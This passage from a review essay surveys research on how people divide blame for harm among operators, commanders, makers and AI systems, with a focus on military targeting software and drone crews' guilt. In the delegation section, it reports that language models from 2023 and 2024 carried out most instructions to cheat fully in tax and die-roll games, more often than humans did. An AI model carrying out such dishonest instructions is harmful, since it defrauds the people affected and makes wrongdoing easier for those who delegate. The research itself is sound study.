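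Unlike Wen's students, a weapons crew usually knows it has help, but knowing may not be enough to correct an inflated sense of control. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Metcalfe and Greene, in which players felt more in control when a game counted near misses as hits, even though they knew where the improvement came from. A gunner whose weapon filters out his small steering errors may therefore overestimate his aim. An officer who approves a strike with one click is in a very different position because she isn't steering anything. Wen's students also rated only their control, not how much credit they deserved.

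### Do people claim successes and pass on failures?

People show self-serving bias even when no AI is involved. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (2025), participants doing a simple movement task could generally tell whether an error was their own, but they still tended to blame the environment for mistakes and credit themselves for successes.

According to *Users taking the blame?* (2023), a paper on service robots, earlier studies found the same bias in people's dealings with technology. Direct evidence from people working alongside a machine is less clear. In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), Jia, Wu and Sundar sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards they told each student, regardless of performance, that he or she had come first or 68th out of 74.

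Winners did not rate their own control significantly higher than losers did (p = .06), and the two groups did not differ significantly in how deliberately they thought the app had acted. Less sociable students claimed more control after winning, but they also saw less intention in the app after losing than after winning, which is the opposite of blaming the app. With so few people and a single question for each judgment, the study could have missed a real bias.

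A much larger set of experiments suggests that people cannot easily shift blame onto an AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a two-member team handling loans at a bank. The first member was always human, and the second was either another human or an AI system. An audit then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member was at fault. Participants rated the first member's share of the responsibility from 0 to 100.

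| Whose responsibility | With a human colleague | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: oneself | 41 | 48 |
| Study 2: an employee, serious error | 51 | 65 |
| Study 2: an employee, filing error | 54 | 65 |
| Study 3: oneself | 48 | 59 |
| Study 4: oneself | 45 | 56 |
| Study 4: an employee called Jo | 55 | 64 |

The human received 7 to 14 points more when the teammate was an AI. The paper gives two averages for the serious error with an AI, 65.59 and 64.59. The 14-point difference uses the higher average, but the lower one fits the other statistics better, so the largest difference was probably 13 points.

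The figures suggest that people still went easier on themselves, although Nyilasy and colleagues write that this effect trumps self-serving bias. In Study 4, people gave themselves 8 to 10 points less than they gave Jo in the same position, whether the teammate was human or not. With a human colleague, they also gave themselves less than half of the responsibility in all three studies that asked about it. People seem to pass some of the blame to a human colleague when they can, and less of it to an AI.

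This is compatible with the lower ratings among cadets who had an AI's advice. The cadets' ratings were lower compared with deciding alone, whereas the bank studies compared an AI partner with a human one and had nobody working alone. An officer could feel most responsible when she decides alone, somewhat less with an AI and least with another officer. No study here tested the same people in all three situations.

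Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. In Study 2, participants saw the AI as less free to act than a human colleague, and this accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the human's responsibility rose on average. Whether people thought the AI had a mind made no such difference in Study 4. The evidence for autonomy is only suggestive because participants rated it after assigning responsibility and may have been justifying the answer they had already given. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports a consistent finding by Kim and Hinds that people gave a robot more of the blame or credit when it behaved autonomously. If autonomy does have this effect, operators may pass less blame to software that labels trucks than to a munition that searches for its own targets.

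It is also unclear whether the bank participants were wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues think a rational person would have split the responsibility equally, since the story gave no reason to assign more of it to the employee or the AI. But an employee can question an AI's output and be held accountable for the result, and many philosophers deny that a machine can be accountable for anything. On that view, a human who works with an AI should take more than half of the responsibility.

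All this evidence comes from online volunteers imagining office scenarios, with no real job, victim or court involved. The bank's AI was also an equal teammate, while an officer using targeting software formally makes the decision, which might shift even more responsibility to her. If officers expect more blame after following software than after following a human analyst, that could be one reason why the Israeli personnel in an earlier experiment approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from humans, though nobody has tested this explanation.

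The four studies provide no evidence about credit because every bank team failed. To test for self-serving bias in a weapons crew, researchers would need ratings from the same people after successes and failures. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026) offers a suitable index. Participants rate how far each result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Suppose ability and effort average 2 points higher than advice and difficulty after correct decisions, and 1 point lower after wrong ones. The index is the mean of those gaps, (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5. A positive value indicates self-serving bias.

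### Delegating in order to act worse

People may also think about blame before they act, and use a machine because it will make a selfish choice feel less like their own. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a payment code. Although this took much longer, about 35 per cent chose it, and they gave the stranger significantly less. Those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to use it. So were people who generally cared more about others, which makes it less likely that the AI simply attracted selfish people.

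Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, varied how people instructed a machine to report die rolls for them. Participants saw ten rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to write rules for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a 2. About 50 per cent were honest when they chose example data to train it, and about 15 per cent when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

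The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest, so a participant could easily be counted as a cheat. Their main results held, however, when they compared the reported numbers instead. The wording of the goal also matters. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with two of the researchers, describes follow-up work led by Neele Engelmann in which fewer people misused a setting called "maximize cheating" than one called "maximize profit". Explaining how the system worked did not reduce misuse.

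Köbis and colleagues asked participants about moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so their study does not show that people cheated through the machine because they felt less responsible. When participants in a second experiment could choose whether to delegate, about half did so whichever kind of instruction was on offer, even the kind that made cheating easiest. In later experiments that let participants try both ways of working, 74 per cent said they would rather do such tasks themselves than delegate them.

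The temptation to cheat may come from delegation itself rather than from AI in particular. Köbis and colleagues found no clear difference between requests to machines and to people in the die-roll game when participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. In a tax game, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and people to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but significant difference. Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game about avoiding a shared loss.

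A human who receives a bad instruction can refuse it. In the two games, people carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die-roll game. Newer models may behave differently, and the games did not test targeting software.

These were games about small sums of money, and cheating in them was plainly wrong. A strike may be lawful, and the operator may gain nothing from it. If the findings apply to weapons at all, they probably apply least to the officer who approves one named target, because she knows what she is authorising. A commander who sets how much doubt the software may accept before listing a target is more like the participant with the dial. He can ask for more targets without deciding to attack a particular doubtful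 one, and he may find it easier to choose a setting called "maximise targets" than one called "accept more mistaken deaths".

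## How do onlookers divide blame between operator, commander, maker and machine?

An officer who feels little responsibility for a death may still be blamed for it by others. Her comrades may stop trusting her, her commanders can remove her from the job, a court may try her, and the public may read her name in the news. If she expects more blame for refusing a strike than for approving one, or more for overruling software than for following it, that expectation can affect her decision. Most studies have examined the public's judgments by giving online volunteers a short story about a harmful outcome and asking who deserves blame. We know far less about the judgments of comrades and commanders, who would be the first to judge an operator.

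### Will people blame a machine at all?

Many people are willing to hold a robot morally responsible, though Sparrow expected them to baulk and some do. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, gave 720 people a dilemma modelled on the film *Eye in the Sky*. A missile strike is about to kill terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing when a child enters the blast zone. Military and legal commanders have approved the strike. Depending on the group, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike. Participants said whether the decision was morally wrong, rated the blame from 0 to 100 and explained their answers.

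The researchers found from explanations such as "it's a machine" that 29 per cent of participants rejected the idea of the AI as a moral agent, and 51 per cent rejected it for the drone. Most of these participants gave the machine little or no blame.

People seem to blame a machine more when it looks more independent. Dawtry and Callan (2024), in *Hazardous machinery*, described accidents in factories, hospitals and other settings, and called the device either a "machine" or an "autonomous robot", changing nothing else. Calling it an "autonomous robot" raised the device's blame by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, but made no detectable difference to the blame for the manager in charge of safety.

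Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan had 164 people divide the blame for workplace failures between a human, a robot and the environment. NC State's press release, *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, reports that people usually blamed the human who operated a robot, but usually blamed the robot when the human only monitored it. The study's abstract, reprinted in the release, supports only the weaker claim that autonomous robots received almost as much blame as the human, and that humans received the most overall. People therefore shifted much of the blame to the robot when the human only monitored it, but still gave the human a large share.

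### Blame for launching and for cancelling

Malle and colleagues excluded people who would not judge a machine. Of the rest, only 22 per cent overall said the decision they had read about was wrong. They judged the human pilot wrong more often for cancelling the strike (26 per cent) than for launching it (15 per cent), but judged the two machines wrong more often for launching (28 per cent) than for cancelling (20 per cent).

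Blame followed the same pattern. After adjustment for overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines received 7.2 points less. The effect was small (d = 0.22), but a second study of 549 people, which compared the pilot only with the AI, gave a similar result of 9.6 points in each direction.

Malle and colleagues favour the explanation that people blame the pilot more for cancelling a strike because they see him as part of a chain of command. His commanders' approval gives him an excuse if he launches, but he needs a justification if he cancels. They found little support for the alternative that people think a human has a stronger duty to launch. When asked what the agent should do, participants supported launching at nearly the same rate for the pilot, the drone and the AI (80 to 83 per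 cent). In a third study, some participants read that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, which fits the chain-of-command explanation, although the change just missed statistical significance (p = .07).

The comparison between human and machine has a weakness. Malle and colleagues randomly assigned people to the stories but then removed about half of those who had read about the drone, so the people who judged the machine may have differed in other ways from those who judged the pilot. They reply that the people they removed mostly gave the machine little blame for either decision, so including them would not change the gap in blame between launching and cancelling.

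If the explanation is right, a superior's approval reduces the blame on an operator who fires and increases it on one who refuses. Nobody has tested whether a software recommendation has the same effect. The dilemma also made refusal look harmful, because a bombing was imminent. In the imagined strike on the tanker, refusing would have done no harm, though the officer would have known this only afterwards.

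### When a commander sends a machine

Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example of the bombed prisoners into a story and gave it to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. In the story, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human called Woods or an AI called EMEX2.

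People judged the act equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI less morally responsible than the human pilot (d = 0.89, a large difference), though its average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. But they held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI (d = 0.65), and this was true in all three countries. When the researchers averaged the ratings of pilot and general, they found no significant difference between the all-human team and the team with an AI pilot.

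Kneer and Christen write in their conclusion that people partly excuse humans higher up the chain of command who work with an autonomous system, but their results show the reverse for the general. He did receive less blame for sending the AI than Woods did for dropping the bomb himself, so he did not take over all the responsibility that a human pilot would have had. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Feier and colleagues, which found that superiors escape punishment more easily when they delegate to machines than to people. This seems to conflict with the general's higher ratings, unless people blame such superiors more but punish them less.

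Dawtry and Callan's third study added an operator. In the story, a commanding officer orders a "technical operator" to deploy an armed humanoid robot during a raid. The robot fires its machine gun in unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl later dies of her wounds. Some of the 282 participants read about a basic robot, and others read about one with better sensors, better recognition of people and objects, and more independence from human oversight.

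| Blame for the girl's death (1–7) | Basic robot | Sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

The more capable robot received more blame, but the two humans did not receive significantly less. People blamed the operator almost as much as the officer who gave the order.

The technology affected how much onlookers blamed the general but not how much they blamed the officer, perhaps because the two experiments changed different things. Kneer and Christen removed a human pilot who could have been blamed, which left the general as the only person to hold responsible. Dawtry and Callan kept the same two people in both versions and changed only the robot.

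### Does mere advice draw blame?

Most targeting software only recommends, so an assistant that gives advice may be a better comparison than an armed robot. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system could only advise the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. It was either active or inactive, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated the responsibility of driver and assistant on a scale from −100 to 100.

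After a crash, people rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. The driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the assistant's. After a near miss, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with the assistant active and the assistant's was 137 points higher, which left the two about level. Whether the assistant used voice or vibration made no difference. Participants held the assistant partly responsible even though they also described it as a tool.

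Onlookers therefore give an AI's advice some blame and a good deal more credit. Evidence on credit is rare, and this finding is discouraging for operators, because an officer whose software finds a real missile launcher may lose more credit for the success than she would escape in blame for a failure. However, the figures of 43 and 28 points come from different groups of people, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

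Longin and colleagues repeated the crash story with 194 people and a warning system that did not use AI. This tool drew no extra blame when it was active, and they conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with ordinary tools. The evidence supports this conclusion well for the blame that the device receives, but less well for the reduction in the driver's blame. When the ordinary tool was active, the driver's rating still fell by about 17 points. The confidence interval for that fall excluded zero, although the researchers' main statistical model found no significant effect. Part of the 28-point fall with AI may therefore come from having any warning system at all.

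### Broken norms and chains of causes

People also look at who did something wrong. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people on cases in driving, medicine and military decision-making, in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants blamed the party that broke a norm more than the one that followed the norms, and it made no difference whether the norm-breaker was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more blame one party received, the less the other did.

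In the tanker strike, the model and the analyst both made a mistake. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged fatal accidents where a human and an intelligent car shared the driving. When both made an error, people blamed the human more than the car. If the same holds for targeting, people would blame the analyst more than the model.

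Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied cases where one party instructs and the other acts. British and American participants rated the blame of each party in a story about hacking bank accounts, using a separate scale from 0 to 100 for each. In some versions a human instructed an AI, and in others the roles were swapped, so the researchers could compare how much blame humans and AIs received for the same contribution.

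| Contribution | Blame if a human made it | Blame if an AI made it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the other to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks on those orders | 87 | 47 |
| Tells the other to make money, without mentioning hacking | 50 | 26 |
| Chooses to hack in order to make the money | 94 | 74 |

For each contribution, the human received 20 to 40 points more than the AI. Kneer and Christen also found that people held an AI less responsible than a human pilot who did exactly the same thing. These results are hard to reconcile with Meier and colleagues' finding that blame does not depend on whether the norm-breaker is human. The stories used in the studies may explain the difference, since Meier's human and machine acted separately, while Carro and Lagnado's AI always gave or received instructions.

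The table also shows that blame depended heavily on who chose the harmful means. When the user ordered the hacking, people blamed the user far more than the AI (87 against 47). When the user only asked for money and the AI chose to hack, they blamed the AI more than the user (74 against 50). Blame barely changed when the AI also picked its own goal of gaining power.

An officer who approves a named target resembles the user who ordered the hacking, because she has authorised the specific act. A commander who asks for more targets and leaves the software to find them is more like the user who only asked for money. By this comparison, observers would blame the officer more than the software, and the software more than the commander. But the officer in the tanker strike doesn't know she is doing anything wrong, whereas the user who orders a hack does.

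In a fourth study, Carro and Lagnado asked about the company that built the machine, which Malle, Kneer and Dawtry did not do in their military stories. The developer had either ignored the results of security tests or never run them, and people judged it to be a major cause of the losses. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the AI had chosen to hack, but hardly changed those of the AI. People seem to divide responsibility among the humans involved and judge the machine separately.

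### How the question shapes the answer

These studies disagree partly because the researchers asked about blame in different ways. Suppose someone divides 100 points of blame for the tanker strike, giving the officer 60 and the commander 40. The survey then adds the software to the list, and she thinks it deserves 30. The officer and commander must now share 70, even if her opinion of them hasn't changed. If she rated each on a separate seven-point scale instead, she could keep the officer at 6 and the commander at 5 and give the software a 3.

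Furlough's participants divided a fixed amount of blame, as did the volunteers who judged bank employees with an AI teammate in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues. In such studies, blaming the machine more necessarily means blaming someone else less. The trade-off that Meier and colleagues report is therefore evidence about people's moral views only if participants could blame both parties fully.

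When people rated each party separately, results were mixed on whether blaming one party more meant blaming another less. Kneer and Christen's respondents blamed the AI pilot less and the general more, although the questions did not require a trade-off. Dawtry and Callan found hardly any trade-off. Participants who blamed the officer more also tended to blame the operator more (r = 0.63), and the blame they gave the robot was unrelated to the blame they gave the operator (r = 0.003).

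The number of parties can affect blame even when each party is rated on a separate scale. In a fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acted on its plans. When the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system, though the user had acted the same way in both cases. The two groups came from separate rounds of recruitment and differed in average age by about eight years, so the description may not explain the whole difference. Still, an investigator who describes a targeting system as a chain of sensors, models and databases might make its operator look less blameworthy than one who calls it "the software".

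Leaving a party off the list also affects how people divide blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 American volunteers acted as jurors in civil cases about harm from generative AI. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, and 36 per cent assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

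Often the company didn't take on all of the AI's share of the blame. In 27 to 73 per cent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, some blame moved to the user or the victim. The range is wide because there are several reasonable ways to calculate the figure. A court that can hold only people and companies liable might therefore blame an operator for more than its members think she did. This applies best to civil claims, in which jurors may split fault by percentage. In a criminal trial, the court usually decides whether one accused person is guilty, which is more like rating that person's blame separately.

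### Is the operator a moral crumple zone?

Elish compared the human nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that this person can absorb the blame for a failure over which they had little control, and so protect the technology and its makers. Experiments can separately test the two claims in this argument, that people keep blaming an operator whose control shrinks and that this blame spares the makers.

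The first claim has good support, within limits. In Dawtry and Callan's study, the operator received about the same blame when the robot was more independent. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with 780 people on a hospital AI that wrongly gave a patient low priority, with fatal results. In some versions a nurse had to authorise each decision, and in others she only supervised and could step in. People held her about equally responsible in both. The public apparently doesn't give much weight to this distinction, which regulators and scholars emphasise.

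People held the nurse much less responsible when she had no part in the decision once the system was running (d above 1.39), so they do not simply blame the closest human. A formal power to stop the machine seems to be enough to attract blame, however hard it would be to use. An officer with 20 seconds to check a target has that power, so these results suggest that the public would judge her much as it would judge an officer with plenty of time. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments did not vary the time available.

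The evidence supports the second claim less well. In the second hospital experiment, some stories described a badly designed system. Either it did not respond to the reasons that people would find decisive, or nobody responsible for it properly understood how it worked. People then held the hospital's technical staff and board more responsible, but they held the nurse exactly as responsible as before. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's study also received heavy blame, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Lima and colleagues in which people expected developers to pay more than users for harm that machines had caused.

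The participants in these experiments knew about the makers' failures because the stories described them. After a real strike, the public may learn within hours that an officer approved it, but may not learn for years how the company tested its model, or ever if the tests are secret. Elish's second claim may therefore hold in practice, even though people are willing to blame a maker whose mistakes they know about.

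Longin's results point against the first claim, since an active AI assistant reduced the responsibility onlookers assigned to the driver. The reduction was modest, and after a crash they still held the driver far more responsible than the assistant. An operator who received bad advice can be blamed somewhat less and still bear most of the blame.

### Do worries about responsibility turn people against autonomous weapons?

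Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often argue that nobody could be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. The American surveys in *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggest that the public partly agrees. Of 1,037 respondents, 57 per cent thought it harder to assign legal accountability for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous drone than by a remote-controlled one, and 55 per cent thought the same of moral responsibility.

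Those beliefs do not seem to explain why people oppose the weapons. In the main experiment, 999 Americans read about a United Nations-backed force planning to attack a suspected insurgent camp in Nigeria, and chose between an autonomous and a remote-controlled drone. With no further information, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous one. Some participants were told that both drones carried the same risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. Others were also told that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful killings. The added promise of accountability did not significantly raise support for the autonomous drone. People who thought responsibility was harder to assign were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

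The risk of error mattered far more. When the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to hit civilians, the odds of choosing it were about ten times as high as when the risks were equal. In a separate survey, 300 people who received no figures guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the remote-controlled one. Much of the opposition may therefore rest on a belief about accuracy that better technology or advertising could change.

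Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about risk. Support was highest in China, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

People may still care about responsibility despite these results. The single sentence about accountable officers may not have convinced participants, or they may have assumed from the start that somebody would answer for any deaths. They were also choosing a weapon before a strike, and they might care a great deal about who is held responsible after one has killed civilians.

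### What serving personnel think

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military. They read about a drone guarding a supply convoy near Mosul. It attacks an approaching car and kills four people, one of them a known insurgent, and five children playing near the road. The drone was either human-operated or autonomous, and one autonomous version was described as weighing its options before attacking. A second sample of 294 civilians, recruited online, read the same stories.

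Respondents then rated their agreement with the statement "The drone is to blame for the action" from 0 to 100. The defence staff averaged 23 for the human-operated drone, and 15 and 18 for the two autonomous versions. The civilians instead gave the autonomous versions higher ratings, averaging about 50 for each, compared with 29 for the human-operated drone.

The low averages suggest that the defence staff mostly rejected the idea of blaming any drone. They do not show that the staff held people responsible instead, because Verdiesen and colleagues did not ask about the operator or the commander. Some respondents may also have counted the crew as part of a human-operated "drone", which would explain why it drew more blame than the autonomous ones. The samples were not representative either. The defence staff received the survey link from colleagues, and the civilians were online workers,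 so the contrast between the groups may reflect nationality or recruitment as well as military experience.

These figures are weak evidence of how an operator's own unit would judge her. Her comrades would know how the software usually performs and how much time she had, and some would have approved similar strikes themselves. That might make them more forgiving than the public, or harsher if they think they would have spotted the tanker.

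## What do drone crews and targeting staff say about their own part in killing?

Most operators' accounts of killing through a screen come from crews of the MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper, which are large armed drones. American and British crews have flown them over Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, often from bases at home. Unlike the cadets and volunteers in the experiments, many of these people have killed, and researchers have interviewed them, surveyed them and read their diaries. But no AI found their targets or aimed their weapons, so their accounts are mainly evidence about killing from a distance and through a screen.

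Joseph Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who has flown drones, describes how a crew shares the work. The pilot flies the drone into position, selects a weapon and releases it. The sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and, if the weapon needs it, guides it in with a laser. Both watch until the weapon hits. In British crews, a mission intelligence coordinator helps make sure the crew is watching or hitting the right people. Analysts, lawyers and commanders follow the mission from elsewhere.

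### After the first kill

For his doctoral research, Campo interviewed 113 pilots and sensor operators from 13 American squadrons and analysed the answers of the 111 who had killed someone. They made up about 4 per cent of all Predator and Reaper crew members. He asked about their feelings before and after strikes, their relationships and their sense of having accomplished the mission.

All but three of the people Campo interviewed had felt nervous before their first strike, with symptoms such as shaking hands or a racing heart. Afterwards, 74 per cent had a significant emotional reaction. Positive feelings such as pride, happiness and excitement were more common (57 per cent) than negative ones such as sadness, anger and shock (32 per cent), and some people had both. For ten people, the negative feelings lasted more than two days, and six of them had still not come to terms with those feelings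 by the time of the interview.

These figures describe emotions, and a person can be elated by a difficult shot without claiming much credit for the result. Campo's listed questions did not ask how responsible people felt. However, according to C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015), he told a conference that pilots called it their personal responsibility to carry out missions and use weapons seriously. That describes the duties of the job but doesn't show how much blame a pilot would accept for a strike that he carried out seriously and that still killed the wrong person.

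About 4 per cent had avoided a strike because they did not want to kill, and half of them tried to hide it from their leaders. Those who hid it may have been right to expect disapproval, since participants in experiments by Malle and colleagues blamed a human pilot more for cancelling an approved strike than for launching it.

Campo's sample probably leaves out some of the people most affected by killing. He interviewed volunteers who were still in their squadrons, and could not reach crew members who had left after severe trauma. An Air Force psychologist told him that Air Combat Command had taken fewer than ten people off flying duties for combat-related trauma in four years, but that figure would not include anyone who resigned without giving the reason. Campo was also a serving officer asking fellow personnel about their conduct, though he promised them anonymity. Some were recalling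 feelings from years earlier, which they could not check against a recording as they could the events of a strike.

### Pride in protecting people

British crews have talked at length to Peter Lee, a professor of applied ethics and former Royal Air Force (RAF) chaplain. *The Distance Paradox* reports that, between 2016 and 2018, he observed both of the RAF's Reaper squadrons and interviewed 45 serving crew members, 21 former ones, and 24 spouses and partners. He sat behind crews during lethal strikes, which few researchers have been able to do. His reports consist mostly of quotations and general impressions, so they show the range of reactions better than how common each one was. Lee told Annie Brookman-Byrne in *There is a spectrum of responses to killing far-off enemies* (2020) that he was a "cautious advocate" of military drones.

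Many of Lee's interviewees thought of themselves as protectors of the troops and civilians below. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) quotes one who says that he does not take life easily, but that killing an insurgent may save a coalition or Afghan soldier. An American told the management researchers Rauch and Ansari that there was no better feeling than sending missiles to help troops whom insurgents had put "in a rough spot".

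People who take pride in protecting others may also blame themselves when they fail. A British pilot whom Lee calls Johnny was watching over soldiers when a bomb hidden under a large puddle destroyed their vehicle. Neither he nor the soldiers searching with detectors could have seen it, yet he said the "feeling of impotence" had stayed with the crew. Another crew member, Ross, found carrying out a strike easier to cope with than having one called off because civilians were near, since that left a dangerous person free to kill. His account suggests that operators may get little satisfaction from holding fire, even when it is the right decision.

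The crews' pride also suffered because they faced no physical risk. Several people in Rauch and Ansari's study said they had no "skin in the game" and no longer felt like soldiers. One diarist had received a medal, a bonus and a free haircut after serving in Iraq. He wrote that people cared much less about his drone work, although he had killed more people doing it.

### Who in a crew feels responsible?

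The evidence only partly supports the idea that guilt follows a person's causal share in a death, so that the pilot and the sensor operator feel most of it and people who only watched feel little.

Sensor operators reacted negatively to killing more often than pilots did in Campo's interviews. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues, describes a sensor operator, whom the paper calls Tom, who guided a missile into a farmhouse after weeks of watching the man who lived there. A wounded person then ran out of the ruins carrying a small child who was not moving. Tom suffered from excessive guilt, had nightmares about the strike and avoided children's parties, although his crew had permission to fire and another person had released the missile.

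A 2022 study by Bufford and colleagues, which Norrholm and colleagues also cite, points the other way. Bufford's team sorted drone personnel into a distressed group and a healthy one. The distressed group contained more pilots who had carried out strikes and more imagery analysts, while the healthy group contained more sensor operators. However, Bufford's team measured general psychological health, while Campo asked about a particular killing. In Campo's study, people with no earlier combat deployment also reacted negatively more often. If many of them were sensor operators, inexperience may partly explain the difference between the roles.

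People who neither fire nor aim can also feel strongly involved. The mission intelligence coordinator whom Lee calls Jamie spoke of "my first weapon event", in which his crew destroyed a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives and unintentionally killed four civilians. Tennies (2019) writes that almost a quarter of the intelligence analysts who support remote operations suffer mental health injuries. Norrholm and colleagues describe a safety investigator who developed nightmares and significant guilt from repeatedly watching recordings of strikes that might have gone wrong, though she had played no part in them. When a clinician told her she had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), she objected that she had only watched videos.

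People with no causal responsibility can therefore feel guilt, so it is a poor guide to how people would divide the blame if asked. Taking part in a strike may still increase guilt. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude that crews who carry out strikes report more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, though the rates of diagnosed PTSD may not differ. Their review calls for some caution because it gives 8.2 per cent as the rate of PTSD among US Army drone operators within two years, whereas Norrholm and colleagues give the same percentage, over the same period, for mental health diagnoses of any kind.

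Commanders are largely missing from this evidence. Lee notes that the officer who authorises a strike may watch the same live video as the crew, but neither Lee nor Campo reports separately on how these officers felt about the deaths.

### What feeds guilt and moral injury

*Moral injury* is lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It differs from PTSD, which doctors diagnose from symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness. Researchers do not agree on exactly how to define moral injury, and Lee worries that the term has become too broad to be useful. For Reaper crews, he suggests limiting it to cases where they watch an atrocity they cannot stop, see something that grievously violates their core beliefs, or accidentally harm a bystander.

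Jamie's strike belongs to the last kind. His crew had acted on the best intelligence available and passed all the legal and operational checks. By the usual standards of control and foresight, he probably deserved little blame, but he described the strike as an "awful nightmare" and said he never wanted to forget it.

A sensor operator named Jake was troubled by a killing that was lawful and hit its intended target. His first shot maimed a Taliban fighter, and he told Lee that he could not carry out a lethal strike again. He had also faced a choice between two men when one weapon could not hit both, and asked what right he had to decide which of them would live to have grandchildren. Later he felt guilty about feeling less guilty, and hated that he seemed able to live with having killed.

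Civilian deaths also stand out in the surveys. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) covers 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. About 6 per cent met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The odds were higher for people who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders or more often felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's injury or death.

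This survey is some of the most direct evidence on self-attribution among people who took part in real strikes. The link between feeling responsible and distress held whether or not people had anticipated the risk to bystanders, so it can appear even where a philosopher would excuse the person. Feeling responsible may make people ill, but people who are already ill may also blame themselves more, and a survey taken at one time cannot show which came first.

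Smaller studies report similar findings. Interviews with 74 American crew members linked only two features of a strike to a higher risk of a negative reaction. Seeing civilian casualties and seeing property damage each roughly doubled the risk. Ten British Reaper operators, interviewed about moral injury, described disturbing images, poor psychological preparation, intense scrutiny and unwelcome experiences when sharing what they had seen.

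In Campo's study, people whose squadrons did not usually socialise after missions were over three times as likely as others to report negative feelings about their first strike. Talking to colleagues may help people see a death as something the whole crew did. It is equally possible that squadrons with good leaders both socialise more and prepare people better.

Surveys about everyday stress can easily miss a rare event that someone remembers for years, which may be why earlier Air Force surveys found little sign that killing troubled the crews. Campo describes a 2011 survey by the psychologist Wayne Chappelle and colleagues in which 15 per cent of Predator and Reaper operators were very or extremely stressed, but nobody listed combat among the main causes. In another survey that year, of 426 crew members, the stress was mostly operational, with shift work a prominent cause. Campo objects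 that such surveys mixed people who had killed with people who never had. In three squadrons he visited, only 42 to 64 per cent of pilots had used a weapon in combat.

### Passing responsibility up the chain

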